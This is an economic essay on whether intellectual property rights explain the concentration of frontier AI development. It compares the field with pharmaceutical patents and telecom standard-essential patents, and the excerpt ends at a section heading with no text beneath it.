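# Intellectual property, the concentration of frontier AI, and competition on safety

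## What frontier AI is built from, and which legal rights cover each part

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. In late 2026 only a few companies can build the best of them, and economists call a field with so few producers concentrated. Intellectual property (IP) means legal rights over things that are costly to create and cheap to copy, such as texts, inventions and confidential know-how. Governments grant these rights so that creators can charge for their work, and each right lets its holder exclude others.

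IP rights let their holders exclude others, which can limit the number of producers in a market, so IP might explain part of why there are so few frontier developers. The obvious competing explanation is that almost no one can afford the chips needed to train a leading model, which would be true even without patents. How much IP contributes matters for safety as well as prices, because the number of developers and the profits they expect affect how carefully they work and how much outsiders can find out.

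### Inputs, products and rights

A developer first needs computing power, meaning tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, was assembling 350,000 of Nvidia's chips, partly to train its next Llama model. *Old Moats for New Models*, by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, puts their retail value at about $10 billion. Developers need capital to buy chips long before revenue from customers can cover the expense. They also need skilled staff, who are scarce because much of the job, such as finding which model designs and training settings work, is learned by trial and error and seldom from textbooks.

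The other inputs are data and training methods. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of words from websites, books and computer code, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the right ones. The finished numbers, called weights, determine what the model does, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. The model produces the outputs that users see, which sometimes include inventions, such as a drug candidate or a better chip layout.

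Copyright lets the owner of a text, image or program stop others from copying, adapting or distributing it, but not from using the facts and ideas inside it. Trade secrecy lets a company stop people from taking, using or revealing its confidential information by improper means. This protection ends when the secret gets out, and it doesn't apply against a rival who works out the same thing independently. A contract lets each party enforce the other's promises, but not against anyone who made no promise. A patent lets its owner stop everyone, including independent inventors, from making, using or selling an invention for about twenty years. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works.

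| Part of a frontier model | Right that may cover it | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Patents and trade secrets in chip design and manufacture | Chip companies |
| Capital | None | – |
| Skilled staff | Contract (confidentiality and non-compete clauses); trade secrecy in what they know | The employer |
| Training data | Copyright in the works; contract, where a licence or a site's terms apply | Authors, publishers, online platforms |
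| Methods | Trade secrecy, sometimes patent | The developer |
| Model weights | Trade secrecy while they stay private; licence terms once released; copyright uncertain | The developer |
| Outputs | Contract (terms of service); copyright where a person contributed enough | The user or the developer |
| Inventions made with AI | Patent, if a person qualifies as inventor | Whoever employs the inventor |

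Developers own the trade secrets in their methods and weights and can enforce them against competitors. Most copyright in training data belongs to outsiders, who can enforce it against any developer, though courts have not yet settled how far it reaches.

Developers protect their own technology mainly through secrecy. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, but by 2023 developers were disclosing less. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes trade secrets as a growing barrier to entry and cites OpenAI's refusal to disclose even the size of GPT-4, which the company justified by both competition and safety. Azoulay and colleagues considered patents much weaker protection, because much AI research may count as an abstract idea, which patent law excludes, and because patent offices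 work slowly compared with the field. They liken AI patents to lottery tickets, cheap enough to buy even when the expected value is low.

### How concentrated the frontier is in late 2026

Most counts of the leading developers come to three or four. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI". The newsletter Interconnects AI counts four substantive sellers of closed models, meaning models whose weights are private. Several other developers are close behind. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists models from Meta and from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek.

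Which companies belong in each of the two groups depends on the measure used. On 23 October 2026, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the new model from Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, a score of 55 on its widely used index. This put Moonshot ahead of two of the supposed leaders for a while, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Anthropic stayed in front. Its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and in November *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that its newer Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group.

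Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, making it an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. How far such models trail the best closed ones is a useful measure of how exclusive the frontier is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index that stays comparable over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and the other 29 are the days that had passed since. Earlier flagships had lags in the same range at launch, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

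Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on particular skills, such as cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts their average lag in general capability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, compared models on cybersecurity tasks in October 2026 and found that the best open-weight one, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025.

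All these figures may understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or not. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Three to seven months is a fair summary of the lag behind published models, but the lag behind the companies' best internal models is probably longer.

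### A natural monopoly without any IP

Vipra and Korinek explain concentration by the shape of the costs. Training is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once whether the model serves ten users or a billion, and GPT-4's training cost more than $100 million. Answering one more question costs very little. Write *F* for the training cost, *c* for the cost of each use and *Q* for the number of uses. A single company then spends

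*C*(*Q*) = *F* + *cQ*,

or *F*/*Q* + *c* for each use, a figure that falls as *Q* grows. If two companies split the same customers, they spend 2*F* + *cQ* between them, so the second company adds a whole training run to the bill and no extra output. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one producer can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. Railways and water mains are the usual examples.

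Vipra and Korinek describe other forces that favor concentration. One model can plan holidays and check code, so a company that sells across many industries spreads its training cost further. Chips, data and experienced engineers are in short supply, and early entrants have already secured theirs. They count trade secrets among the barriers, but their main argument would hold even if every exclusive right were abolished. They expected one or a few producers at the frontier and fierce competition just behind it.

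Competition over the following year was stronger than that. In the revised version of *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) report that 16 AI laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4, and that OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under 20 months. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model among the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra describe prices as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of each use.

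But such low prices do not refute the natural-monopoly argument. A company that charges only *c* never earns back *F*, and must rely on investors' money until rivals drop out or its product becomes distinctive. Korinek and Vipra therefore kept their warning that economies of scale may later push the market towards concentration.

### The reply from fast followers

Goldstein and Salib think that the later stage will not come. They first argue that the fixed cost, *F*, should be judged relative to demand. They roughly estimate that a leading model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion in revenue. On those numbers, a second company of the same kind would raise the industry's total cost by about a sixth, from $6 billion to $7 billion. This duplication is wasteful, but the market can support it, and users may gladly pay for the choice, since some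 prefer one model for code and another for prose.

They then argue that followers can get close to the frontier cheaply, because doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If it takes a thousandfold increase, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach about 80 per cent of the leader's performance. They also cite an estimate that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3 model of late 2024, which outperformed GPT-4 after a training run that cost just over $5 million.

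The arithmetic gives Goldstein and Salib's fast-follower argument less support than they claim. If costs halve every eight months, a follower who arrives six months after the leader still pays about 60 per cent of the leader's bill, which is hardly "cheap", as they call it. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, the same rate gives a sixfold saving, but the headline figures differ about twentyfold. Part of the gap arises because the $5 million figure for DeepSeek V3 leaves out the company's earlier research. Goldstein and Salib concede this and answer that others can now repeat the recipe without paying for that research. But the follower's discount then depends on what leaders and earlier followers have let out through publications, departing staff or model outputs, and trade secrecy and contract can narrow those channels. The fast-follower argument is therefore partly about IP,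 although they present it as one about technology.

Goldstein and Salib's other main point is that reinforcement learning has broken a loop that some antitrust scholars fear, in which more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. They say progress now depends on engineers who build good practice environments, where a model can try hard problems and check its answers, and they call user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". Vipra and Korinek had also thought such network effects minor. But practice environments are expensive too, and a developer can keep them secret more easily than a public web page, which weakens Goldstein and Salib's argument.

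The main question is still whether a six-month-old model is a real substitute for the newest one. Interconnects AI describes a market in which many people still pay for the most capable model because each new generation can do valuable things the last could not, while older abilities become nearly free. Goldstein and Salib welcome this because a short period of high profit rewards the leader for innovating. But it leaves about four companies in control of the frontier, where the newest capabilities and risks appear.

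### Complementary assets

Azoulay and colleagues expect a concentrated market even though they agree that imitators will catch up with the technology. They borrow a framework from the economist David Teece, who asked in 1986 why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. Part of his answer was appropriability, the degree to which the inventor can keep the knowledge to itself. The rest was control of complementary assets, the things besides the idea that a company needs to sell it, such as factories, distributors or a trusted brand. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of insulin, a market that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after their formulation patents ran out.

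For frontier AI they list six such assets: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve a model to millions of users, safety and governance procedures, influence over benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback that improves the model. Their central claim is that formal IP and secrecy "are unlikely to durably prevent" entry by innovative firms, but control of these assets will probably produce a highly concentrated market. Newcomers would be confined to building applications on other companies' models. Safety and governance procedures are on the list because an established company can meet strict requirements more easily than a new one. They compare this to the European Union's privacy law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated.

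The best evidence for the theory is the leak of Meta's first Llama model. Meta offered the model to selected researchers in early 2023, and within about a week its weights were circulating online for anyone to take. The leak proved irreversible, and by the end of that year 30 per cent of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced descended from Llama. Customers still went on adopting the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as the theory predicts. The episode is only a partial test, because Llama was well below the frontier when it leaked, and nobody has seen what would happen if a leading company's best weights leaked.

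Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot had matched the technology but lacked the complementary asset, computing power. It also planned to publish the model's weights so that other organisations could run it on their own machines. An open release lets a developer's model run on other organisations' chips, but the developer has to share the income with the chips' owners. Most of those chips are in the United States. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone there since 2022, and about 10 per cent has gone to China.

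### When a right entrenches

An exclusive right entrenches an incumbent only if it meets two conditions. It must burden rivals more than the incumbent, by raising their costs or barring their entry, and it must restrict them where the need for computing power and capital does not already do so.

For the first part, the cost has to be compared with the developer's revenue. If every developer had to pay $500 million for licences to its training data, OpenAI, with expected revenue above $13 billion in 2025, would spend about 4 per cent of its revenue on them. A start-up with a tenth of that revenue would spend about 40 per cent. In the notation above, the licence fee is part of *F*, and a larger *F* favours whoever has the most customers. Azoulay and colleagues see this danger in data licensing. But copyright can favour newcomers too, because damages for past copying fall on companies that have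 already copied. Contract terms can also disadvantage large companies. Meta's Llama licence covered only companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users, so it restricted only Meta's largest rivals.

The second part is to consider what would change if the right disappeared tomorrow. A university laboratory without chips would be no closer to the frontier. The relevant rivals are those that have money and computing power but still trail, such as Amazon. It owns one of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, yet its best open-weight model was about three months further behind the frontier than that of Moonshot, a start-up in China, where chips are much scarcer. Amazon may have aimed for a cheaper model, or kept a better one private. But the order is hard to explain by computing power alone, and Amazon plausibly also lacks know-how that leading developers guard as a trade secret.

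Rights are also limited by national borders. An American patent or copyright applies to Moonshot only to the extent that the company, or someone hosting its model, does business in the United States, so the same right may constrain Amazon more than a Chinese competitor. A right can matter even if it only delays competitors. One that held followers back by three more months would double the lag that Raschka measured for Kimi.

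## Pharmaceuticals: strong exclusive rights and expensive research

The drug industry relies on patents more than almost any other. Like frontier AI developers, drug companies spend heavily before the first sale and fear that a rival will reproduce the result for much less. Economists have studied drug patents for decades, so pharmaceuticals offer some of the best measurements of how strong exclusive rights affect entry and later research when fixed costs are high.

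### Why one patent is worth so much

Much of the cost of a new drug comes from candidates that fail. *Patents and New Product Development in the Pharmaceutical and Biotechnology Industries*, by the economist Henry Grabowski, reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the compounds companies examine in the laboratory reach human trials, and only about 20 per cent of those win approval. He and two colleagues collected the costs of 68 drugs from ten multinational companies and estimated that each drug approved in the late 1990s had cost its developer more than $400 million, including the cost of failures. About 70 per cent of that went on human trials.

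Investors also want a return on money they lock up for a decade. At 11 per cent a year, the rate Grabowski uses for the industry, a dollar spent *t* years before launch has cost 1.11^*t* dollars by launch day, so the cost doubles in a little under seven years. Adding this cost brings the average to $802 million.

Copying the finished drug costs a few million dollars. Since 1984, US law has let a generic manufacturer win approval by showing that its version is bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers the same active ingredient to the body in the same way. The manufacturer can rely on the original company's evidence that the drug is safe and effective. The antidepressant Prozac lost more than 80 per cent of its US sales within a month of its first generic competitors entering the market in September 2001.

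A patent on the molecule stops this until it expires, and rivals find it hard to get around. A chemist can alter the molecule, but the altered version is a new drug and needs its own trials. An engineer can often design around a patented circuit and sell the result straight away. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Edwin Mansfield describes a study of 48 new products in which he and his colleagues asked companies how much patents raised the cost of imitation. The median answer was about 30 per cent for drugs, 10 per cent for chemicals, and 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. Even so, rivals imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products in the sample within four years.

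### What companies report

Mansfield (1986), in *Patents and Innovation*, asked a random sample of 100 US manufacturers to estimate what share of their inventions from 1981 to 1983 they would not have developed without patent protection. The table gives the estimated share for drugs and chemicals. For the other industries, it gives Mansfield's rougher summary, which covers inventions that needed patents to be developed or introduced.

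| Industry | Inventions that depended on patents |
|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 60% |
| Chemicals | 38% |
| Petroleum, machinery, fabricated metal products | About 10–20% |
| Electrical equipment, instruments, primary metals | Fewer |
| Office equipment, motor vehicles, rubber, textiles | None |

*A Survey of Empirical Evidence on Patents and Innovation* (Sampat, 2018) describes a similar contrast that the British economists Taylor and Silberston found in 1973. They asked companies how much they would cut research if patent owners could not refuse to license their inventions at a modest royalty, a rule known as compulsory licensing. Across all industries, companies expected to cut research by 8 per cent, while drug makers expected to cut it by 64 per cent.

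In a 1994 survey, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) asked American industrial laboratories more broadly for what share of their recent inventions each form of protection had been effective. Their main results use 1,165 replies. Drug laboratories said patents had been effective for about half of their new products, compared with about a third across all industries. But patents did not rank first for new products in any industry. Laboratories generally rated secrecy and reaching the market early as more effective, and secrecy's rating had risen the most since a similar survey in the 1980s. Many companies also patented for reasons that had little to do with protecting a product. For 82 per cent of patented inventions, respondents gave blocking rivals' patents as one reason.

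Survey answers may be biased because drug companies gain from telling economists that they need patents. Evidence from what companies did is more mixed. Sampat describes a study by Qian of 26 countries that introduced drug patents between 1978 and 2002. Qian detected no general rise in drug invention by domestic companies, though the more developed countries may have gained. But most of the 26 countries were small markets, and their inventors could already earn patent profits in rich countries. The result is therefore compatible with patents having a large effect on drug invention in the United States or Europe.

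### How patents let small companies in

A small company selling a discovery faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers will not pay for an idea until they know what it is, and once they know, they no longer need to pay. A patent removes much of this problem because the seller can explain the invention and still sue anyone who uses it without a licence.

Gans, Hsu and Stern (2002), in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?*, studied 118 projects at American start-ups in biotechnology, software, electronics, machinery and instruments. They recorded whether each start-up competed with established companies or cooperated with them by licensing the technology or selling the whole business. More than a third cooperated overall, compared with more than half in biotechnology and about a fifth in industrial equipment. Holding a patent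 on the technology raised the probability of cooperation by about 23 percentage points, after controlling for venture-capital backing and the cost of building factories and sales channels.

Among start-ups that could use patents to stop an established company from developing the same thing, and that also needed its complementary assets, such as factories or a sales force, 56 per cent cooperated with it, compared with 14 per cent of those for which neither was true. Gans and colleagues studied only start-ups that had already brought something to market, so their figures leave out any that somebody else's patent had kept off the market.

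Cooperation brought newcomers into drug discovery without displacing the largest companies. By 1997 biotechnology had contributed to more than half of newly approved US drugs. None of the ten largest drug companies that year had started out in biotechnology, and seven of them had been among the top fifteen in 1973. Uneven returns help to explain why. By Grabowski's figures, the most valuable tenth of drugs launched in the early 1990s accounted for about half of all the value, and only the top three tenths earned back the average development cost. A company with one drug will probably lose money on it, while a company with forty can expect a few successes to pay for the rest. So small companies tend to do the early research and then pass the drug to a large one for trials and marketing.

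Patents matter more to start-ups than the surveys of large companies suggest. Sampat cites a survey of 1,332 young American companies in which biotechnology firms ranked patents as their most important source of competitive advantage and software firms ranked them last.

### How the same rights keep rivals out

Humira, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis and other immune diseases, is the best-known example of a company extending its exclusivity by accumulating patents on one drug. US regulators approved it at the end of 2002, and the main patent on the antibody itself expired in 2016. By then the manufacturer, AbbVie, had obtained many later patents on the drug's formulation, manufacture and use against particular diseases. A federal appeals court in Chicago put the total at 132 in a 2022 ruling. Amgen won US approval for a near-copy in September 2016, but agreed in a settlement not to sell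 it there until January 2023. In Europe, near-copies went on sale in October 2018, more than four years earlier.

The court rejected the argument that holding so many patents was itself an antitrust violation. But a large number of patents gives the owner an advantage even if most are weak, because a rival has to defeat every patent that covers its product. Suppose 20 patents cover the rival's version, and it has a 90 per cent chance of defeating each. If the cases are independent, its chance of defeating all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so settling and delaying its launch can be the sensible choice.

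An established company can also buy a potential rival and shut its project down. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) explains the motive with an economic model. As an invented example, suppose a company earns $100 million from its drug. If a start-up launches a competing drug, each company will earn $40 million. If the established company owned both drugs, it would earn $110 million. Finishing the new drug will cost another $20 million. The start-up would finish it, since it would earn $40 million. The established company would not, since the second drug would add only $10 million to its earnings. But it would lose $60 million if the start-up succeeded, so it can pay the start-up far more than the project's net value of $20 million and then abandon the project.

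Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, or a drug in development, for the same type of condition that worked by the same mechanism. After the sale, overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue in development than other acquired projects. The two groups had developed at similar rates before the sale, which counts against the idea that buyers were picking up projects already in trouble. The buyers were not mainly after the staff either, since only 22 per cent of the target companies' inventors went to work for the buyer. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which companies must notify the US competition authorities.

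From these patterns, Cunningham and colleagues conservatively estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to end a competing project. Patents strengthen the motive for such acquisitions. The fall in development was concentrated where the buyer's own drug faced few competitors and had a long time left on its patent, so there was more profit to protect. The overall harm to society is less certain, because the hope of selling to a large company also encourages people to found start-ups.

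### Gene data and gene patents

Exclusive rights also affect people who want to build on an invention, which economists call follow-on innovation. Economists have used the human genome to measure the effects of two kinds of control over similar material.

In the late 1990s the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing the human genome. Celera kept its sequences in a private database and restricted access by contract. Its control of any one gene lasted two years at most, because the public project later sequenced the same genes and published the results. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2013) compares the genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that were public from the beginning, and also tracks Celera's genes as they moved from private to public. Celera's control reduced later scientific research and product development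 by 20 to 30 per cent. Although that control was brief, the shortfall persisted after the sequences became free.

Sampat and Williams (2019) asked the same question about patents. Simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would mislead, because people apply for patents on the genes they expect to be valuable. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others. An application that reaches a lenient examiner has a better chance for reasons unrelated to the gene's promise, so any later difference in research is probably due to the patent. With both methods, they found that patents had no strong effect in either direction on the number of scientific publications, diagnostic tests and clinical trials.

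Sampat suggests that the results differ because a gene patent normally publishes the sequence, while a database owner has to grant access before anyone can see the data. A scientist can therefore start work on a patented gene without asking permission, and the patent holder must notice and go to court to stop her. Surveys of academic biomedical researchers fit this account. Few reported that patents had restricted their work, and most did not know about the patents in question, but control over physical materials such as biological samples did hinder them.

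Patents in some fields have a larger effect than the mild one found for gene patents. Sampat also reports a study by Galasso and Schankerman of patents that came before a US appeals court, which assigns judges at random. Some judges are more likely to invalidate patents, so chance partly determines which survive. When judges invalidated a patent, later patents cited the invention about 50 per cent more often. The increase came mostly from computing and communications, electronics, and medical instruments and biotechnology, and there was no significant effect for drugs and chemicals.

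### The German patents

A government can leave a patent in force but take away the owner's power to refuse a licence. The United States did this on a large scale after the First World War. It seized German-owned patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and American companies could then license the chemical ones without their former owners' consent.

The economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena (2012) used this episode to measure the effect of compulsory licences on invention. They sorted nearly 130,000 US chemical patents into narrow technical classes and compared classes in which American companies had licensed German patents with related classes in which they had not, before and after the war. American inventors produced about 20 per cent more patents in the licensed classes. Much of the gain took years to arrive, plausibly because patents leave out much of the practical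 skill needed to run the German processes, which American chemists still had to learn.

Moser and Voena's result shows what licensees can do with access. It is weak evidence of how compulsory licensing affects future research, because the seizure came as a wartime surprise, after German companies had already made the inventions. Companies that expected compulsory licences might invest less in research. Taylor and Silberston's figure of 64 per cent measures drug makers' fear of compulsory licensing, which they had reason to exaggerate.

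### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Frontier AI developers, like drug companies, have high fixed costs. Goldstein and Salib roughly estimate that training a leading model costs $1 billion, which is close to Grabowski's figure of $802 million for developing a drug. Copying a model can also be cheap for anyone who obtains its weights.

Frontier AI developers can rely on secrecy in a way that drug companies cannot. A drug company has to hand its molecule to every customer, and a competent chemist can analyse it. A developer that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, so a rival has to train its own model. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, a follower six months behind still pays about 60 per cent of what the leader paid, while a generic manufacturer pays less than 1 per cent of the cost of a new drug.

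Sampat describes Moser's finding, from work on nineteenth-century exhibitions, that chemical inventors turned from secrecy to patents after the publication of the periodic table in 1869 made chemicals easier to analyse, and so to copy. Rivals can already learn something about a closed AI model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. If distillation becomes a good enough substitute for the weights, developers will have more reason to seek legal protection.

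As long as AI developers rely mainly on secrecy, Celera is a closer parallel than the gene patents. Outsiders cannot study private weights or training methods unless the developer lets them, just as scientists could not use Celera's sequences without the company's permission. The parallel is limited because researchers shut out of a closed model can often use an open-weight model a few months older, whereas a particular gene has no substitute. Copyright in published text is closer to the gene patents, because anyone can read the material and the owner has to go to court to enforce its rights, as authors and publishers have done over AI training.

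Buying rivals to close them down is probably less effective in AI than in pharmaceuticals. The buyer of a drug company gains control of the patent on its molecule, so former employees cannot use the molecule elsewhere. Much of an AI start-up's value lies in what its staff know, and they can leave. The profits that the buyer is protecting are also shorter-lived if competitors catch up within months. A developer whose advantage rests on computing power or a large customer base has longer-lasting profits to protect, so its motive for closing rivals could be as strong as a drug company's.

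Drug companies must also prove that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. This requirement creates much of the fixed cost and gives regulators access to confidential trial results. It also lets governments bargain for more evidence, as the United States does by offering extra months of exclusivity for trials in children. Developers of general-purpose models face no comparable trial requirement. If governments introduced one, its effect on concentration would depend on whether followers could rely on the leader's evidence, as generic drug manufacturers do. If they could not, every newcomer would have to repeat the tests, and the cost would be hardest to bear for the developers with the fewest customers.

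Medicines and frontier models differ most in what a patent covers. One patent can protect a whole medicine, because the product is a single molecule and a close substitute needs its own trials. A frontier model combines many techniques, and two models built in different ways can do the same job, so a patent on one technique rarely blocks a competing product. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh found that in industries whose products combine many inventions, companies more often collect patents to use in negotiations. Telecommunications equipment and software are such industries, and they are a better guide than pharmaceuticals to what patents would do in frontier AI.

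## Telecom standards: when everyone must license the same patents

A mobile phone combines thousands of inventions from competing companies, and it must follow the same technical standards as the networks it joins. Engineers cannot design around a patent on technology that a standard requires, because a phone that didn't follow the standard could not connect. Mobile telecommunications is therefore the industry where patents on small parts of a complex product are most likely to keep newcomers out.

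### How a patent becomes essential

3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies, has written the main mobile standards since 1998. Network operators, equipment makers and chip designers send engineers to its working groups. If a group needs a way for phones to correct errors in a weak signal, for example, several companies submit proposals. The engineers compare them in simulations and choose one, or a mixture, by consensus. Manufacturers then build phones and networks to the agreed standard.

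A company can apply for a patent on its proposal before the standards group meets. If the group adopts the proposal, the patent becomes standard-essential, meaning that anyone who follows the standard must use it. Engineers who draft the standard have a reason to steer it towards their employers' patents. Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011) found that the owner's involvement in the process mattered more than technical merit for getting a patent into a 3G standard.

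ETSI, the European standards body, asks its members to declare patents that may be essential to a standard and to promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. It does not check whether the declared patents are essential. By the start of 2004, companies had declared 6,872 patents and applications for the leading 3G standard, covering 732 separate inventions. *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007) cites a technical study that judged only about a fifth of the patents declared for 3G to be essential.

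A FRAND promise doesn't set a price, so the patent owner and the manufacturer negotiate one. If they fail, a court may have to set it. For example, when Motorola offered Microsoft licences to patents on Wi-Fi and video compression, Microsoft calculated that the terms would cost it more than $4 billion a year. In 2013 an American judge set the fee at about $1.8 million a year.

Companies use two arrangements to avoid negotiating over every patent. In a cross-licence, two companies let each other use their patents, and the one with the weaker collection pays the difference. In a patent pool, several owners offer their patents together for one fee. A pool for Wi-Fi, launched in 2005, combined the patents of six companies. It charged 55 cents a unit for a manufacturer's first 500,000 units and 5 cents for each unit beyond 40 million a year, so small manufacturers paid more per device. Manufacturers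 with a licence from the pool still had to deal with every patent owner outside it.

### Hold-up, royalty stacking and hold-out

Hold-up means demanding a higher price once the other side has sunk costs and cannot switch. In Lemley and Shapiro's model, a patent owner threatens to sue a manufacturer that is already selling a product. If the owner wins, the court may issue an injunction, an order to stop selling the product.

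They first work out the royalty without that threat. Let *V* be the value that the patented feature adds to each unit, compared with the next best alternative. Let *θ* be the probability that a court would uphold the patent and find that the manufacturer infringed it, and *B* the share of the gains that the owner wins in bargaining. The benchmark royalty is *θBV*. With *V* = $1, *θ* = 0.4 and *B* = 0.5, it comes to 20 cents a unit.

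An injunction would cost the manufacturer much more than the feature is worth, because it would lose sales of the whole product while it redesigned one part. Let *M* be its profit margin per unit, *L* the share of sales it would lose, and *C* the redesign cost as a fraction of the feature's total value. If the manufacturer prefers to fight in court and redesign only if it loses, the negotiated royalty exceeds the benchmark by the fraction

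*C* + *L*(*M* − *V*)/*V*.

Lemley and Shapiro assume that *M* = $10, *L* = 10 per cent and *C* = 20 per cent. The overcharge is then 20 per cent for the redesign plus 90 per cent for the lost sales. This 110 per cent overcharge raises the royalty from 20 cents to 42 cents a unit. On the same figures, the royalty would be 24 cents a unit even if the feature had a free and equally good alternative, so that *V* was zero.

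Negotiating before the product is designed removes only part of the overcharge. Avoiding a patented feature means losing its value for certain, even though a court might have invalidated the patent, so a manufacturer will pay as if the patent were sure to be valid. The holder of a patent with an even chance of being upheld then earns twice the benchmark royalty. Standards make the problem worse because a single manufacturer cannot redesign one. The standards body would have to reopen the standard, and everyone who had built compatible products would have to change them.

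Royalty stacking occurs when many patent owners each claim a royalty on the same product. Suppose a handset sells for $200 and costs $160 to make, leaving $40 before royalties. If fifteen owners each ask for 1.5 per cent of the price, or $3, the total is $45 and the manufacturer loses $5 on every phone. Because each owner sets its demand without regard to the others, together they can stop a product that would have paid them all. If an established rival has enough patents of its own to cancel twelve of the fifteen claims, it pays $9 per phone and keeps $31. The patents entrench the established company because they cost it relatively little but make a newcomer's phone unprofitable.

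Estimates of the actual royalty stack for 3G phones in the mid-2000s were of this order. Lemley and Shapiro saw figures as high as 30 per cent of a phone's price, calculated by adding up the royalties patent owners asked for before any cross-licensing. They also cite a figure of about 20 per cent after cross-licensing, from Bekkers and West (2006), *The Effect of Strategic Patenting on Cumulative Innovation in UMTS Standardization*. Later estimates, based on the royalty income that patent owners report, come to only a few per cent of the value of all phones sold, which suggests that asking prices are a poor guide to what manufacturers pay.

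Patent owners complain of the opposite problem, hold-out. A manufacturer uses the patents without a licence and drags out negotiations, knowing that a lawsuit takes years and that losing may cost it little more than the royalty it should have paid. Large manufacturers can afford this better than small ones, and small patent owners suffer most.

### GSM and the companies that came later

GSM, the European digital standard that went into service in 1991, was the first major test of essential patents. Its designers worried that a single patent owner could block the whole system. Bekkers, Verspagen and Smits (2002), in *Intellectual property rights and standardization*, compiled a database of the patents declared essential to GSM and found that the finished standard still contained many of them.

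Motorola had the strongest patent collection. It preferred exchanging patents to selling licences for cash, and exchanged them mainly with Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel. By the mid-1990s these five companies also supplied most of the world's GSM equipment. *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000) traces how patents and alliances shaped the industry. A manufacturer outside this group with no patents to trade had to pay several owners for licences or stay out of the market. But the match between patents and market shares does not prove that patents caused the concentration, because these companies were also among the most experienced makers of telephone equipment and had helped to write the standard.

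The early leaders did not keep their position. In 2012 Samsung overtook Nokia as the largest maker of mobile phones, and Huawei passed Ericsson as the largest maker of telecom equipment. Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft, and Siemens, Ericsson and Motorola also gave up or sold theirs. Samsung and Huawei had spent years contributing to later standards and building their own patent collections. In 2021 Huawei announced that it would charge other companies up to $2.50 for each 5G phone.

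Apple entered in 2007 with almost no mobile patents and large profits from other products. It paid Nokia to settle a patent dispute in 2011, and that year joined a group of companies that bought the patents of Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian equipment maker, for $4.5 billion. So essential patents kept newcomers out of GSM for about a decade at most, and the companies that entered had enough money to buy or develop patents to trade. Each new generation of the standard also gave them a new chance to contribute. Evidence of entry by small companies without such resources is much harder to find.

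### Whether hold-up slows innovation

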